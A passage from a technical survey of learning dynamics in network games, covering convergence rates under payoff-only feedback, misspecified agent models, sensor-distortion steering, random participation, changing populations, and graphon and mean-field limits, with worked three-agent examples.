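| Exact gradient, small fixed steps | Shrinks by a constant factor per round | A fixed number more |
| Noisy, unbiased gradient | Order of 1/t | 10 times as many |
| Two costs per round | Order of 1/t | 10 times as many |
| One cost per round, 2018 analysis | Order of 1/t^(1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
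| One cost per round, 2021 analyses | Order of 1/t^(1/2) | 100 times as many |

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour obtain the rates 1/t^(1/2) and 1/t under a weaker condition than strong monotonicity. They require F(s)·(s − s*) ≥ ν‖s − s*‖² for some ν > 0 and every allowed s, so the inequality only has to hold relative to the equilibrium s*. One of their examples has three players with cost s_1s_2s_3 + s_i² and strategies between −1 and 2. Player 1's gradient depends on the product s_2s_3, so sensing the sum of its rivals' strategies would not be enough. A player that learns only from its payoff doesn't need to know about this dependence. However, their basic method draws perturbations from a normal distribution, which can take strategies outside the allowed set, so keeping them inside requires an adjustment like the one above.

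Zero-sum games are harder because μ can be zero and gradient play can cycle. Methods such as extra-gradient, which tests a trial move before each step, prevent cycling when gradients are available. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) notes that these methods would require players to coordinate their trial moves if they saw only payoffs. It instead adds to each gradient estimate a small pull towards a fixed point that fades over time. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) had proved convergence with this kind of regularisation, but without a rate.

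More recent rates for zero-sum games measure how much players could still gain by deviating, so their exponents are not directly comparable with those in the table. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) considers network games in which players randomise over finite lists of actions and all payoffs sum to zero. After T rounds, the possible gain from deviating from the current strategies is on the order of 1/T if players see gradients and about 1/T^(1/5) if they see only their payoffs. Reducing the second bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

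When two players see only their own payoffs, the best possible convergence rate depends on which strategies must converge. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the rate is 1/t^(1/2) for strategies averaged over the whole history. For the players' current strategies, it is 1/t^(1/3) on average and 1/t^(1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) notes that players can converge faster if they also observe their opponents' actions.

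An agent can learn from even less than its payoff. In *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026), players see only which of two outcomes they prefer. Their play still converges to a Nash equilibrium with probability 1 in ordinal potential games, where a single function rises whenever a player improves its own payoff by changing strategy alone. The three-agent example is such a game, with −U as the function. But a player cannot tell from comparisons how large a gain or loss is, so it cannot measure its regret in the usual way.

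### Learning the cost function during play

Lin and colleagues motivate payoff-only learning with Cournot competition, where a firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output. Such a firm often has a better option than payoff-only learning. In the Cournot market used earlier, a firm that knows its production cost lacks only the slope of the demand curve, which it can estimate by varying its output at random and observing the price. Because the slope stays the same, the firm can combine data from every round, while a payoff-only learner needs a new estimate of its gradient whenever anyone's strategy changes.

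Jiang, Shanbhag and Meyn (2013) pair each agent's gradient step with a separate learning problem for the unknown parameter. The data for this problem do not depend on how the agents play; a firm might, for example, estimate demand from an outside survey.

Agents usually learn from data generated by play itself, the case Meigs, Parise and Ozdaglar (2019) study in *Learning in repeated stochastic network aggregative games*. According to Huang and Hu (2022), in *Distributed Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Learning in Locally Coupled Network Games*, agents in the 2019 paper can observe what they need for learning, such as the aggregate of their neighbours' strategies. Huang and Hu allow several unknown parameters per agent and drop the requirement that every round of updates bring strategy profiles closer together.

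In Huang and Hu's model, an agent knows the form of its cost function but not the weights in its local aggregate. After each round it observes its cost and its neighbours' strategies. It uses the cost to calculate the value of the aggregate, which includes random noise. It then estimates the weights by least squares, using all past rounds. Agents also exchange messages and move towards a best response under their current estimates.

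Each agent must add random variation to its own strategy so that others can learn. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 3 always make the same move if they start together. Agent 2 then cannot tell whether their weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, because both pairs give the same sum. Once agents 1 and 3 vary their strategies independently, agent 2 can separate their effects.

Huang and Hu prove that the agents' base strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability 1 under conditions that include a strongly monotone stacked gradient and bounded noise. The errors in the weights shrink almost as fast as 1/√k over k rounds. The strategies that agents actually play remain in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium but do not converge, because the random variation continues.

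An agent with linear quadratic costs may not need the weights, because it can work out its aggregate from its cost and use that in a gradient step. This fails when its strategy is 0, because its cost is then 0 whatever the neighbours do. Huang and Hu's requirement that the aggregate be recoverable from the cost also fails there.

A sensed aggregate does not help an agent that is uncertain about the rest of its cost function. Suppose agent 2's best response is a + c·z_2, and it has to learn that a = 1 and c = 0.25. Two rounds with different aggregates are enough if there is no noise. But if play has already settled, agent 2 knows only that a + c·(20/7) = 12/7. It could conclude that a is 12/7 and c is zero, so that its neighbours do not matter. This mistake is harmless as long as nothing changes, because agent 2 still plays its best response, but it would respond wrongly if agent 1 later changed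 its strategy.

Some mistakes persist even though they lower an agent's payoff. In *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018), agents observe only their realised payoffs and may not know that they are in a network. They treat the aggregate as an unknown state of the world, choose what seems best and update their beliefs. Play can settle at a selfconfirming equilibrium, where each agent's strategy is best given its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them.

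For example, suppose strategies in the running example cannot be negative and agent 3 believes that its aggregate is −4 or less. It plays 0, has a cost of 0 and learns nothing. Agents 1 and 2 settle at 4/3. Agent 3's best response would also be 4/3, with a cost of about −0.89, but it never finds this out. Random experiments would let it do so.

Agents can also pool what they learn. *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2022) models agents who rely on an information platform to estimate an unknown parameter that affects their payoffs. The platform gives each agent more data, but its data still come only from strategies that agents have played.

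### Agents with the wrong model of the signal

Zhu and Han, in *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*, consider agents who sense their aggregate with noise and explain it with too simple a model. The noise is normally distributed with mean zero. Each agent knows its own cost parameters but not the network. It assumes that

sensed aggregate = θ_i · f_i + noise

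where f_i is something it can observe and θ_i is a coefficient it learns. If f_i is always 1, the agent treats its surroundings as constant. It might instead use the average strategy of the whole population, or that of a few neighbours it pays attention to.

The agents reach a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept due to the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, when two conditions hold. Each agent's strategy is best according to its model, and its coefficient fits the data that everyone's play generates as well as possible. Zhu and Han measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With normal noise of the same variance in the model and in reality, it equals

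(z_i − θ_i f_i)² / (2σ_i²)

where σ_i² is that variance. The best coefficient makes the predicted mean as close as possible to the true aggregate z_i.

Agents who assume a constant end up at the Nash equilibrium, but Zhu and Han claim that agents who watch only some of their neighbours end up somewhere else. In their formula, such an agent ignores the neighbours it doesn't watch and divides the weights of the others by the number it watches.

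This claim conflicts with the paper's condition for the coefficient, which gives θ_i = z_i/f_i. The prediction θ_i f_i then equals z_i whichever neighbours the agent watches, so the agent responds to the true aggregate and the result is again the Nash equilibrium. The only exception is when f_i is 0 and z_i is not, because then no coefficient fits.

Suppose agent 2 in the example watches only agent 1. At the Nash equilibrium, it senses 20/7 on average, while agent 1 plays 10/7. It concludes that θ_2 = 2, in effect attributing agent 3's influence to agent 1. It then plays 1 + 0.25·2·(10/7) = 12/7, which is its true best response.

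The equilibrium shifts only if the coefficient is constrained. If agent 2 refused to let θ_2 exceed 1, all three agents would settle at 4/3, as Zhu and Han's formula also predicts. Agent 2 would predict an aggregate of 4/3 while the true average was 8/3, and it would have to keep its model even though its predictions were wrong by the same amount, on average, in every round.

Varying conditions could have a similar effect. Suppose agent 1 sometimes played 1 while agent 3 played 3, and sometimes the reverse. The sum would always be 4, but the best single coefficient on agent 1's strategy would be 1.6, which predicts a sum of 1.6 in the first case and 4.8 in the second. Zhu and Han's equilibrium has only one strategy profile, so it excludes this variation. Their result for agents who watch the population average has a similar gap. They set θ_i to the total weight of the agent's neighbours,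 which fits exactly only if the neighbours' weighted average strategy equals the population average.

Zhu and Han define the value of misspecification as the change in the agents' total cost, relative to total cost at the Nash equilibrium:

(total cost at Berk-Nash − total cost at Nash) / (total cost at Nash)

They interpret a positive value as a loss, but the total cost at the Nash equilibrium is negative in their model, as their proof shows, so a loss produces a negative value. When agent 2 insists on θ_2 ≤ 1, total cost rises from −3.51 to −3.11 and the formula gives −0.11. Dividing by the absolute value of the equilibrium cost would correctly give a loss of 11%.

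They also prove that the size of this measure is at most proportional to the difference between the true network and the one agents perceive. The bound compares the equilibria of two games, so it does not depend on how agents came to misperceive the network. It applies to agents whose coefficients are fixed at the wrong values, but not to agents who can freely fit them.

### Plans made from different models

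Some agents must commit to a strategy before they can sense anything. *Game-to-Real Gap* (Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous race car whose developers prepare its overtaking policy in advance. Each agent imagines a version of the game, computes a Nash equilibrium for that version and plays its own part in the equilibrium. The game-to-real gap is the agent's actual cost minus the cost it predicted. An agent whose own model is correct can still have a gap because of another agent's error.

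Their main result is that for any given number, there is a network game with quadratic costs in which every agent's gap exceeds that number, however closely the agents' models must agree. This holds whether the agents disagree about what each would do alone or about the network.

Suppose the three agents on a line would choose 1, 0 and −1 alone. They play these same strategies at the Nash equilibrium, because the influences of agents 1 and 3 on agent 2 cancel out. Now suppose agent 2 mistakenly thinks agent 1 would choose 0.9 alone. Agent 2 computes an equilibrium with this number and plays its own part of it, while agent 1 plays 1 and expects a cost of −0.5.

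| Coupling | Agent 2 plays | Agent 1's actual cost | Agent 1's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.029 | −0.493 | 0.007 |
| 0.7 | −3.5 | 1.95 | 2.45 |

The mistake is the same size in both rows, but at a coupling of 0.7 the game is close to the limit of about 0.707 at which strong monotonicity fails, and the network amplifies the mistake. In Ferguson and colleagues' exact formula, agent i's gap is the sum, over all other agents, of how far each departs from agent i's prediction times how much each unit of that departure changes agent i's cost. The formula holds because agent i plays what it planned and its cost is linear in the others' strategies.

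When agents agree on the network but disagree about stand-alone preferences by at most δ, the gap is at most proportional to δ/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of I − P, P is the matrix of interactions, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, σ is about 0.65 at the lower coupling and 0.01 at the higher one. The bound also grows with the size of the stand-alone preferences and of the interactions. For instance, if agents 1 and 3 wanted 1,000 and −1,000 when alone, the same mistake of 0.1 would give agent 1 a gap of about 7 at a coupling of 0.25. For any given network and preferences, the gap shrinks to zero as the differences between the agents' models do.

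Misjudging a less central agent can produce a larger gap than misjudging the most central one, so an agent should not choose which of its beliefs to check by centrality alone. In a ten-agent example, agent 4 overestimates what one other agent would do alone. Its gap is 3.11 if the error concerns agent 5, which has the highest Bonacich centrality, and 3.78 if it concerns the less central agent 3. The gap depends on how strongly the misjudged agent affects agent 4 through the agents that agent 4 responds to.

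These gaps arise because the agents cannot revise their plans. At a coupling of 0.7, agent 1 would sense an aggregate of −3.5 instead of the 0 it expected and could start adjusting at once. If every agent sensed its aggregate and took small enough gradient steps, the wrong forecasts would no longer matter, because gradient play does not use forecasts of other agents.

### Steering agents through the signal

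Whoever controls the sensor an agent relies on has some influence over what the agent does. Zhu and Han call the deliberate use of this influence cognitive arbitrage. A designer adds a small error to each agent's reading without changing the agent's cost function. Each agent then plays a best response to the altered reading, believing the reading is correct.

Suppose the controller wants all three agents in the running example to play 2. An agent plays 2 if its reading is 4. When all three play 2, agent 2's true aggregate is already 4, so the controller adds 2 to the readings of agents 1 and 3 only.

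| | Honest readings | Distorted readings |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 10/7, 12/7, 10/7 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Cost of agents 1 and 3, each | −1.02 | −1 |
| Cost of agent 2 | −1.47 | −2 |

Agent 2 gains while the others lose, although its own reading is correct. Agents 1 and 3 would each lower their cost to −1.125 by playing 1.5, but their readings lead them to stay at 2.

Strong monotonicity limits how far a distortion can move the equilibrium. If the errors form a vector e, and gradients change at a rate of at most κ₂ with the aggregate, the equilibrium moves by at most κ₂‖e‖/μ. In this example the bound is about 1.09 and the actual movement is 0.86. The same error has more effect when μ is small, so such games are easier to steer.

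In Zhu and Han's model, a designer tries to minimise the agents' total cost with a limited budget for distortion, and larger errors use up disproportionately more of that budget. Zhu and Han derive a formula for the best errors and show that adding random noise does not help in their model, because only the average error affects the agents' average strategies. In their simulation, twelve agents each watched about three neighbours, and the designer adjusted the distortions much more slowly than the agents learned. The largest distortion, 0.86, went to one of the more central agents, and total cost was lower than without intervention.

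The formula assumes that agents misperceive the network in the way questioned above. If agents can fit their coefficients freely, they respond to the distorted reading through the true network, and a designer who uses the formula will miscalculate. Steering works equally well on agents who treat their aggregate as a constant, as long as they believe their readings, so it doesn't require agents to have a wrong model of the network.

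To calculate the right errors, the designer also needs to know every agent's cost parameters, the true network and how agents turn readings into strategies. A controller who can see the agents' strategies could instead find the errors by trial, raising an agent's reading a little when its strategy is too low.

As with false messages, agents can detect the distortion if they also observe their costs. In the example, agent 1's reading of 4 implies a cost of −2, but its actual cost is −1. It can work out from this cost that its true aggregate is 2, and move to 1.5. Distorting the reading has no effect on a payoff-only learner, which never uses it. However, such a learner may need many thousands more rounds to reach equilibrium. An agent that uses its reading for each step and occasionally checks it against its costs can learn quickly and still notice a constant distortion, unless its costs arrive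 too late or come from the same controller as its readings.

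## What if the network and the participants keep changing?

In the online market, different shoppers arrive every day, and some sellers run out of stock. Each day is therefore a new game with its own Nash equilibrium, and a seller learns that day's sales only after setting its price. Sellers cannot expect to play each day's equilibrium, but they may learn a strategy that works well on average.

### A new game every round

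In 2024, Al Taha and colleagues modelled such a system as a network game that chance changes in every round:

- Each link weight G_ij takes a new random value between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean.
- Agent i takes part with a fixed probability p_i.
- Participants sense the weighted sum of the other participants' strategies, divided by N, and take a gradient step.
- Absent agents keep their strategies and affect nobody.

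These random events are all independent, both within a round and between rounds. Al Taha and colleagues prove that if costs are strongly monotone on average and step sizes diminish, play converges with probability 1 to the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent minimises its expected cost. With linear quadratic costs, this is the game on the average network, where agent j's weight for agent i is the mean of G_ij times p_j. With other costs, the two games can differ because the average cost may not equal the cost of the average aggregate.

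Suppose the links in the three-agent example are fixed, but each agent takes part in only 80% of rounds. The average coupling falls from 0.25 to 0.2, and the agents converge to about (1.30, 1.52, 1.30) instead of (1.43, 1.71, 1.43). This profile is not an equilibrium of any particular round. Agent 1's best response is 1.38 when agent 2 takes part and 1 when it does not.

### Why the randomness averages out

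At the limit profile, agent 1's gradient is −0.076 when agent 2 takes part and 0.304 when it doesn't. Agent 1 therefore makes a small upward move in four rounds out of five and a downward move four times as large in the fifth, and these cancel on average. With a fixed step size of 0.5, the agents would never settle, and each would typically be about 0.1 from its limit. With diminishing steps, the moves keep shrinking.

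The general proof splits the gradient that an agent senses into the gradient of its expected cost and noise with mean zero. Absences also slow an agent down, since on average it moves only p_i times as far per round. The proof allows for this by dividing each agent's squared distance from its limit s̄_i by p_i. Let V_k be the sum of these terms in round k. Then

expected V_{k+1} ≤ V_k − 2τ_k μ‖s^k − s̄‖² + τ_k² C N

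where C depends on the size of the gradients and on the participation probabilities. The last term is the noise. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the total noise is finite and V_k settles at some value. That value must be zero, because otherwise the progress terms would add up to infinity and make V_k negative.

In their 2023 paper on linear quadratic games, Al Taha and colleagues had each agent divide its step by its own participation probability to make up for missed rounds. The later proof shows that this correction is unnecessary, so agents don't need to know how often they take part.

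Strong monotonicity needs to hold only on average. At a coupling of 0.8, unconstrained gradient play in the three-agent example diverges on the fixed network. If each agent takes part 80% of the time, the average coupling is 0.64, which is below the limit of about 0.707. With strategies restricted to the range 0 to 20, play then converges to about (9.1, 12.6, 9.1), whereas the strategies would rise to (17, 20, 17) if all the agents always took part.

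Errors in sensing the aggregate average out in the same way if they have mean zero and bounded variance, as Al Taha and colleagues point out for linear quadratic games. If agent 1's sensor reads 0.4 too high or too low with equal probability, the agent's gradient is off by 0.1 in either direction, and these errors cancel on average. They would not fully cancel if the gradient depended on the square of the aggregate, because the average of the squared readings is higher than the square of the true value.

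### How long does it take?

With steps of 1/(μ·p_min·k), where p_min is the lowest participation probability, Al Taha and colleagues bound the expected distance of the whole profile from its limit after k rounds by

√(ND/k)

The constant D depends on μ, p_min and the largest possible strategies and gradients. The factor N appears because the distance covers all agents. A typical agent's own distance is of the order of √(D/k), which does not grow with the population if D stays the same.

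For example, suppose strategies and gradients are at most 1 in size, μ is 0.5, and every agent takes part 90% of the time. Then D is about 24, and a typical agent is within 0.1 of its limit after about 2,400 rounds. If agents take part only 10% of the time, the formula gives 488,000 rounds.

This overstates how much absence slows learning. When everyone has the same small participation probability p, D grows roughly as 1/p³ because the proof uses a loose bound on the noise. Absent agents do not move and so add no noise, and a direct calculation that accounts for this gives a constant of 1/(μ²p) in this example. Agents who take part 10% of the time then need about 4,000 rounds, nine times as many as agents who take part 90% of the time, as expected given that they update one-ninth as often.

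Steps such as 1/k^0.75 can be chosen without knowing μ or p_min. Play still converges with probability 1, and the distance eventually falls faster than 1/k^c for any c below 0.25. Choosing steps close to 1/k brings the guaranteed rate close to 1/√k, but as on a fixed network, convergence can then be very slow if μ is small.

### How good is the limit in a single round?

An agent that plays its limit strategy could usually have done better if it had known which agents would participate. Al Taha and colleagues show that the possible gain is small in large populations. Each of the N terms in an agent's aggregate has a weight of at most 1/N, and the terms vary independently, so high and low values tend to offset each other. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the aggregate is likely to be from its mean. Making the bound hold for all N agents at once adds a factor of √(log N).

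The result is that in any given round, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with

ε = 4L_z·[ s_max·√(n·log(4nN/δ)/(2N))·(2 − δ/(2N)) + δ·s_max/N ]

where s_max is the size of the largest allowed strategy and L_z limits how fast an agent's cost changes with its aggregate. The table sets n, s_max and L_z to 1 and δ to 0.05. It also gives the simpler bound from the 2023 paper for linear quadratic games with α = 1, and a third bound that uses the curvature of the cost.

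| Bound on what any agent could gain | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| General costs | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Linear quadratic costs, 2023 formula | 0.15 | 0.017 |
| Linear quadratic costs with own curvature 1 | 0.0026 | 0.00004 |

The general bound is weak for a thousand agents. In this example, the aggregate can change an agent's cost by at most 2, so the bound of 0.60 is almost a third of the largest possible effect. The bound also applies to only one round at a time, and may fail in one round out of twenty.

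The third bound is much smaller because an agent's cost is bowl-shaped, so a strategy slightly away from the minimum raises it very little. If the agent's aggregate differs from the mean by d, it could gain at most ½d² by changing its strategy. Since d is of the order of √(log N/N), the possible gain is of the order of log N/N.

These bounds apply to the limit profile, which the agents only approach. To cover the learning period, Al Taha and colleagues bound each agent's regret, which is the difference between its cost in a round and the lowest cost it could have had given that round's aggregate. This benchmark is demanding because it compares the agent with one that knows the aggregate in advance. The expected average regret over T rounds is at most a multiple of √(ND/T), which reflects the loss from learning, plus terms that reflect the loss from not knowing which agents will participate.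 Those terms shrink as √(log N/N) and do not depend on T, so only a larger population reduces them.

The first term has a factor of N, so larger populations may need more rounds. The factor appears because we bound a single agent's error by the distance of the whole profile. If we also average regret over the agents, the same argument gives a multiple of √(D/T), and N times fewer rounds are enough for the same bound.

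### The simulated market

Al Taha and colleagues tested the 2023 results on the online market, with two categories of product. The probability that a customer was interested in buying two products together was 0.8 if the products were from the same category and 0.3 otherwise. A customer would want at most 2 of a product in one category and at most 10 in the other.

Prices, averaged over 100 trials, converged to the equilibrium of the average market for every population size tested. The researchers also compared each seller's profit with what it could have earned that day by choosing its best price. The largest relative gap fell over time and fluctuated less in larger markets.

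They then let each seller take part on only 90% of days. Prices converged more slowly and the gap fluctuated more. The size of the fluctuations is unsurprising, because averaging over each day's 100 customers had made the links quite stable. Within a category, the day-to-day standard deviation of a link's weight is only 0.04 when all sellers are present, compared with about 0.24 with absences.

Absences also change the prices that sellers learn. In a large market with half the sellers in each category, the equilibrium prices are about 0.64 and 4.28 if everyone is always present, and 0.67 and 4.34 if each seller is absent 10% of the time. An absent seller's price no longer deters customers from buying related products, so the others can charge slightly more.

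### When agents have only a few neighbours

Dividing the aggregate by N makes sense in a market where each product may be related to a large share of the others. But if each agent keeps only three neighbours as the population grows, its aggregate shrinks towards zero. With 1,000 agents and strategies of at most 1, the aggregate is at most 0.003. The agents then hardly affect one another, so the ε-Nash guarantee is not very informative.

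If the aggregate is a plain sum, a few neighbours can have a large effect, but their absences no longer average out. If the three-agent example is extended to a very long line in which each agent takes part 80% of the time, agents away from the ends converge to 1.67. In 4% of rounds, both of an agent's neighbours are absent and it could lower its cost by 0.22 by playing 1 instead, however many agents are added to the line.

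Play still converges in such a network because the convergence proof does not require agents to have many neighbours. If the others play their limit strategies, an agent that must choose before it knows who will take part cannot do better on average than by playing its own. The possible gain of 0.22 is how much the agent would gain in those rounds by knowing the participants in advance.

### When absences and errors are related

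An agent's participation may be correlated with its neighbours', which the model rules out. If the three agents are all present in the same 80% of rounds, they update only when everyone is there, so they converge to the original equilibrium, (1.43, 1.71, 1.43). If agents 1 and 3 are never present at the same time as agent 2, all three learn to play 1. In both cases the agents learn strategies that suit the rounds in which they take part, which is probably what they want, but the result is not the equilibrium the theorem describes.

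Conditions can also persist from one round to the next. Bad weather may close several shops for a week, and a heatwave keeps demand for electricity high. Chandak, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation*, study gradient play in strongly monotone games with persistent noise. Persistence need not slow learning much. If the noise depends on the past only through its current state, known results still give an expected squared distance of the order of 1/k.

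Learning is slower when the noise has a long memory, because old errors keep pushing the agents in the same direction and averaging removes them slowly. Chandak and colleagues prove that if the correlation between errors h rounds apart fades only as 1/h^δ, with δ between 0 and 1, the squared distance after k rounds has a bound of order 1/k^δ. For δ = 0.5, cutting the bound on the distance itself tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times for independent noise.

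Chandak and colleagues also consider independent errors that are occasionally so large that their variance is infinite. In their simulation of 12 wireless links sharing four channels, convergence slowed as extreme errors became more common, and when they were most common, the strategies did not appear to converge.

These results concern errors that are added to the gradient and whose distribution does not depend on the agents' strategies. They do not directly cover links and absences with a long memory, because the effect of a missing neighbour depends on that neighbour's strategy.

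### When agents leave for good

Averaging over past rounds helps only if those rounds resemble future ones. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that standard equilibrium concepts remain meaningful only if a changing sequence of games eventually stabilises. In Al Taha and colleagues' model, the games never stabilise, but the probabilities that generate them do, which gives the agents a fixed target. That target changes if participants join or leave permanently.

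Suppose all three agents are present for the first 1,000 rounds and reach their equilibrium, and then agent 3 leaves for good. The new equilibrium for agents 1 and 2 is 4/3 each. The table shows how many more rounds they need to cover 99% of the distance to it.

| Step size | Further rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 in every round | 10 |
| 1 for one round, ½ for two, ¼ for four, and so on | about 61,000 |
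| 1/k in round k | about 377,000 |

The step sizes that remove noise best leave long-standing agents almost unable to adapt. Fixed step sizes keep agents responsive, but random absences and sensing errors then prevent them from converging exactly. Halving a small fixed step size roughly halves the bound on the remaining squared error and doubles the time agents need to adapt.

The halving schedule in the table comes from *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent counts rounds from its own arrival, so newcomers take large steps while older agents take small ones. The schedule's steps are at most twice as large as those under 1/k, so it reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

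Lei and colleagues study games in which agents cooperate within coalitions that compete with one another, and both agents and coalitions can come and go. They prove that with suitable fixed steps, the error shrinks exponentially between changes in membership. Each change can add new error, so the bound on the error just before the next change goes to zero only if the time between changes grows. In a simulation that began with 30 agents, with changes about every 1,000 rounds, fixed steps were slower than diminishing ones at first but faster later.

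Departures cause another problem for these agents because they rely on messages. Members of a coalition keep running estimates that must add up to the right total, and an agent that simply left would take its share with it. Lei and colleagues therefore have a departing agent pass its share to its neighbours in the coalition, so it cannot leave at the same time as all of them. Agents that sense their aggregates do not need this handover, because a departing neighbour's strategy disappears from their aggregates in the next round.

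An agent can have low average regret and still fail to keep up with such changes. If it has no regret for 9,900 rounds and then a regret of 1 in each of the next 100, its average regret is 0.01. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give recent rounds more weight in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*. If each round counts 1% less than the one after it, the weighted average regret in this example is 0.63. They study two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs change over time, and their bounds depend on how much the equilibrium moves.

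The system's operator may also be able to slow the changes. *Admission Control for Games with a Dynamic Set of Players* considers players who arrive at random, adjust their actions by best responses and eventually leave, as users of a wireless network or a cloud service might. When arrivals are rare, the players spend most of their time at an equilibrium, though a different one after each change, but if arrivals are too rare, the system has few users and much of its capacity goes unused. The best arrival rate depends on reward functions that the operator doesn't know, so the paper proposes an algorithm that learns the highest rate at which play is still at equilibrium for a chosen share of the time. *Gamekeeper* extends the approach to networked systems in which players follow other local rules designed to reach an equilibrium.

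## How does this scale to large populations and to reinforcement learning?

If each of N agents has a strategy of n numbers, an agent that senses its local aggregate receives n numbers per round, regardless of the population size. An agent that relies on messages receives n numbers from each neighbour if everyone estimates a common average, and N·n from each neighbour if everyone estimates the whole strategy profile. For example, suppose 10,000 households each plan their hourly electricity use for the next 24 hours, and each can exchange messages with ten others. Each household would receive 24 numbers per round by sensing, 240 by estimating the average, and 2.4 million by estimating the whole profile.

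| What a household relies on | Numbers from each neighbour | Numbers received per round |
|---|---|---|
| Sensed aggregate | none | 24 |
| Average estimated from messages | 24 | 240 |
| Whole profile estimated from messages | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |

At eight bytes per number, the last row comes to about 19 megabytes per household per round. Sensing requires little communication because the sum is formed outside the agents. The loads on a power grid, for example, add up whether or not anyone measures them.

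### How many rounds?

Small messages do little to reduce total communication if the agents need many rounds. With τ = μ/L², the convergence proof for strongly monotone games guarantees that the distance to equilibrium shrinks tenfold in about 4.6·(L/μ)² rounds. If the game also has a potential, setting τ = 1/L lowers this bound to about 2.3·L/μ rounds. Neither formula contains N, but L/μ can depend on the shape of the network.

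With the cost function of the three-agent example, μ stays above 0.5 and L below 1.5 however long the line of agents gets, so six rounds are enough for a tenfold reduction even with a million agents. If one agent is instead linked to fifteen others that have no other links, L/μ is about 62, and the same reduction can take about 140 rounds even though there are only sixteen agents. If each aggregate is divided by N, as in the online market, adding agents need not raise L/μ.

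Agents that rely on messages also have to wait for information to spread. On a line of 10,000 firms that average their estimates as the three Cournot firms did, each round shrinks the most persistent disagreement by only about one part in 30 million. Reducing it tenfold takes about 70 million rounds, compared with six for gradient play with sensed aggregates on a line of any length.

### Replacing the network with a limit

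A gradient learner can ignore the size of the network, but someone who wants to predict where play will end up cannot. One solution is to describe a large network by a graphon, a function W(x, y) that gives the probability or strength of a link between agents of types x and y. Types are numbers between 0 and 1, and the local aggregate becomes an integral:

z(x) = ∫ W(x, y)·s(y) dy

In the simulated online market, W takes two values, one for pairs of products in the same category and one for all other pairs. An equilibrium of the limit game therefore has two prices, one per category, however many sellers the market has.

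*Graphon games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2018) bounds the distance between this limit equilibrium and the equilibrium of a finite network drawn at random from the graphon. The bound depends on the number of agents. The paper also relates the limit equilibrium to a game in which agents do not know which network was drawn, so the limit can describe agents who know only how links form.

The remaining error can be calculated in an example with N agents, where agent i has cost ½s_i² − s_i(1 + 0.75·z_i) and z_i is the sum of its neighbours' strategies divided by N. Each pair of agents is linked independently with probability 1/2. In the limit of large N, every agent is linked to half the population, so s = 1 + 0.75·0.5·s and all agents play 1.6. In an actual network, some agents have a few more links than others, and their equilibrium strategies typically differ from 1.6 by about 0.6/√N, which is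 0.06 for 100 agents and 0.006 for 10,000. If everyone in that network played 1.6, an agent could reduce its cost by only about 0.18/N on average by deviating.

The method suits dense networks, in which the number of neighbours grows with the population. A long line has so few links per agent that its graphon is zero everywhere. Under a zero graphon, each agent would play 1, as it would alone, but agents in the middle of the line actually play 2.

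Researchers have since extended graphon games to agents whose circumstances change over time. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) credits Gao and colleagues with the first such results, for linear-quadratic games. It also cites later proofs that equilibria on finite networks approach the equilibrium of the limit game.

### Agents whose circumstances change

An electric car's owner has to consider how full the battery will be tomorrow as well as today's price of charging. Li and colleagues describe such problems as Markov games, in which the current state and everyone's actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent chooses a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, to maximise its total reward. A reward t rounds ahead counts γ^t times as much as one today, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In reinforcement learning, agents improve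 their policies using the rewards they receive.

Many methods estimate a Q-function, which gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and then follows its policy. This function can be hard to estimate because its value may depend on the states and actions of every other agent. Ten neighbours with five possible actions each can act in almost ten million combinations.

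Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced these combinations with the neighbours' average action, which leaves 1,001 possible averages in the example. They assumed that an agent's value is an average of separate effects from each neighbour. Under that assumption, the first-order errors from replacing each neighbour's action with the average cancel, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The average action is a local aggregate, but the agent must also observe the state.

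Mean-field games replace the population with a distribution, the share of agents in each state. Agents are interchangeable, and each agent's reward and next state depend on its own state and action and on this distribution. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy and a distribution such that the policy is best given the distribution, and the distribution results when everyone follows the policy. As in a Wardrop equilibrium, each agent ignores its own effect on the aggregate. According to *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023), known results show that this policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game, with ε of order 1/√N.

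An agent in a large population may not need to sense the distribution. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) explains that if the aggregate follows a predictable path as the population grows to infinity, an agent can treat it as a known function of time, so its policy needs only its own state and the time. For example, suppose each car is plugged in at 6 p.m. with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The share plugged in typically differs from 30% by 4.6 percentage points with 100 cars, but by less than half a point with 10,000.

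This fails when something affects everyone at once. If a cold evening makes all owners more likely to charge their cars, adding more cars does not average the effect away, so sensing total demand gives an owner useful information that a timetable doesn't.

### Sharing policies instead of strategies

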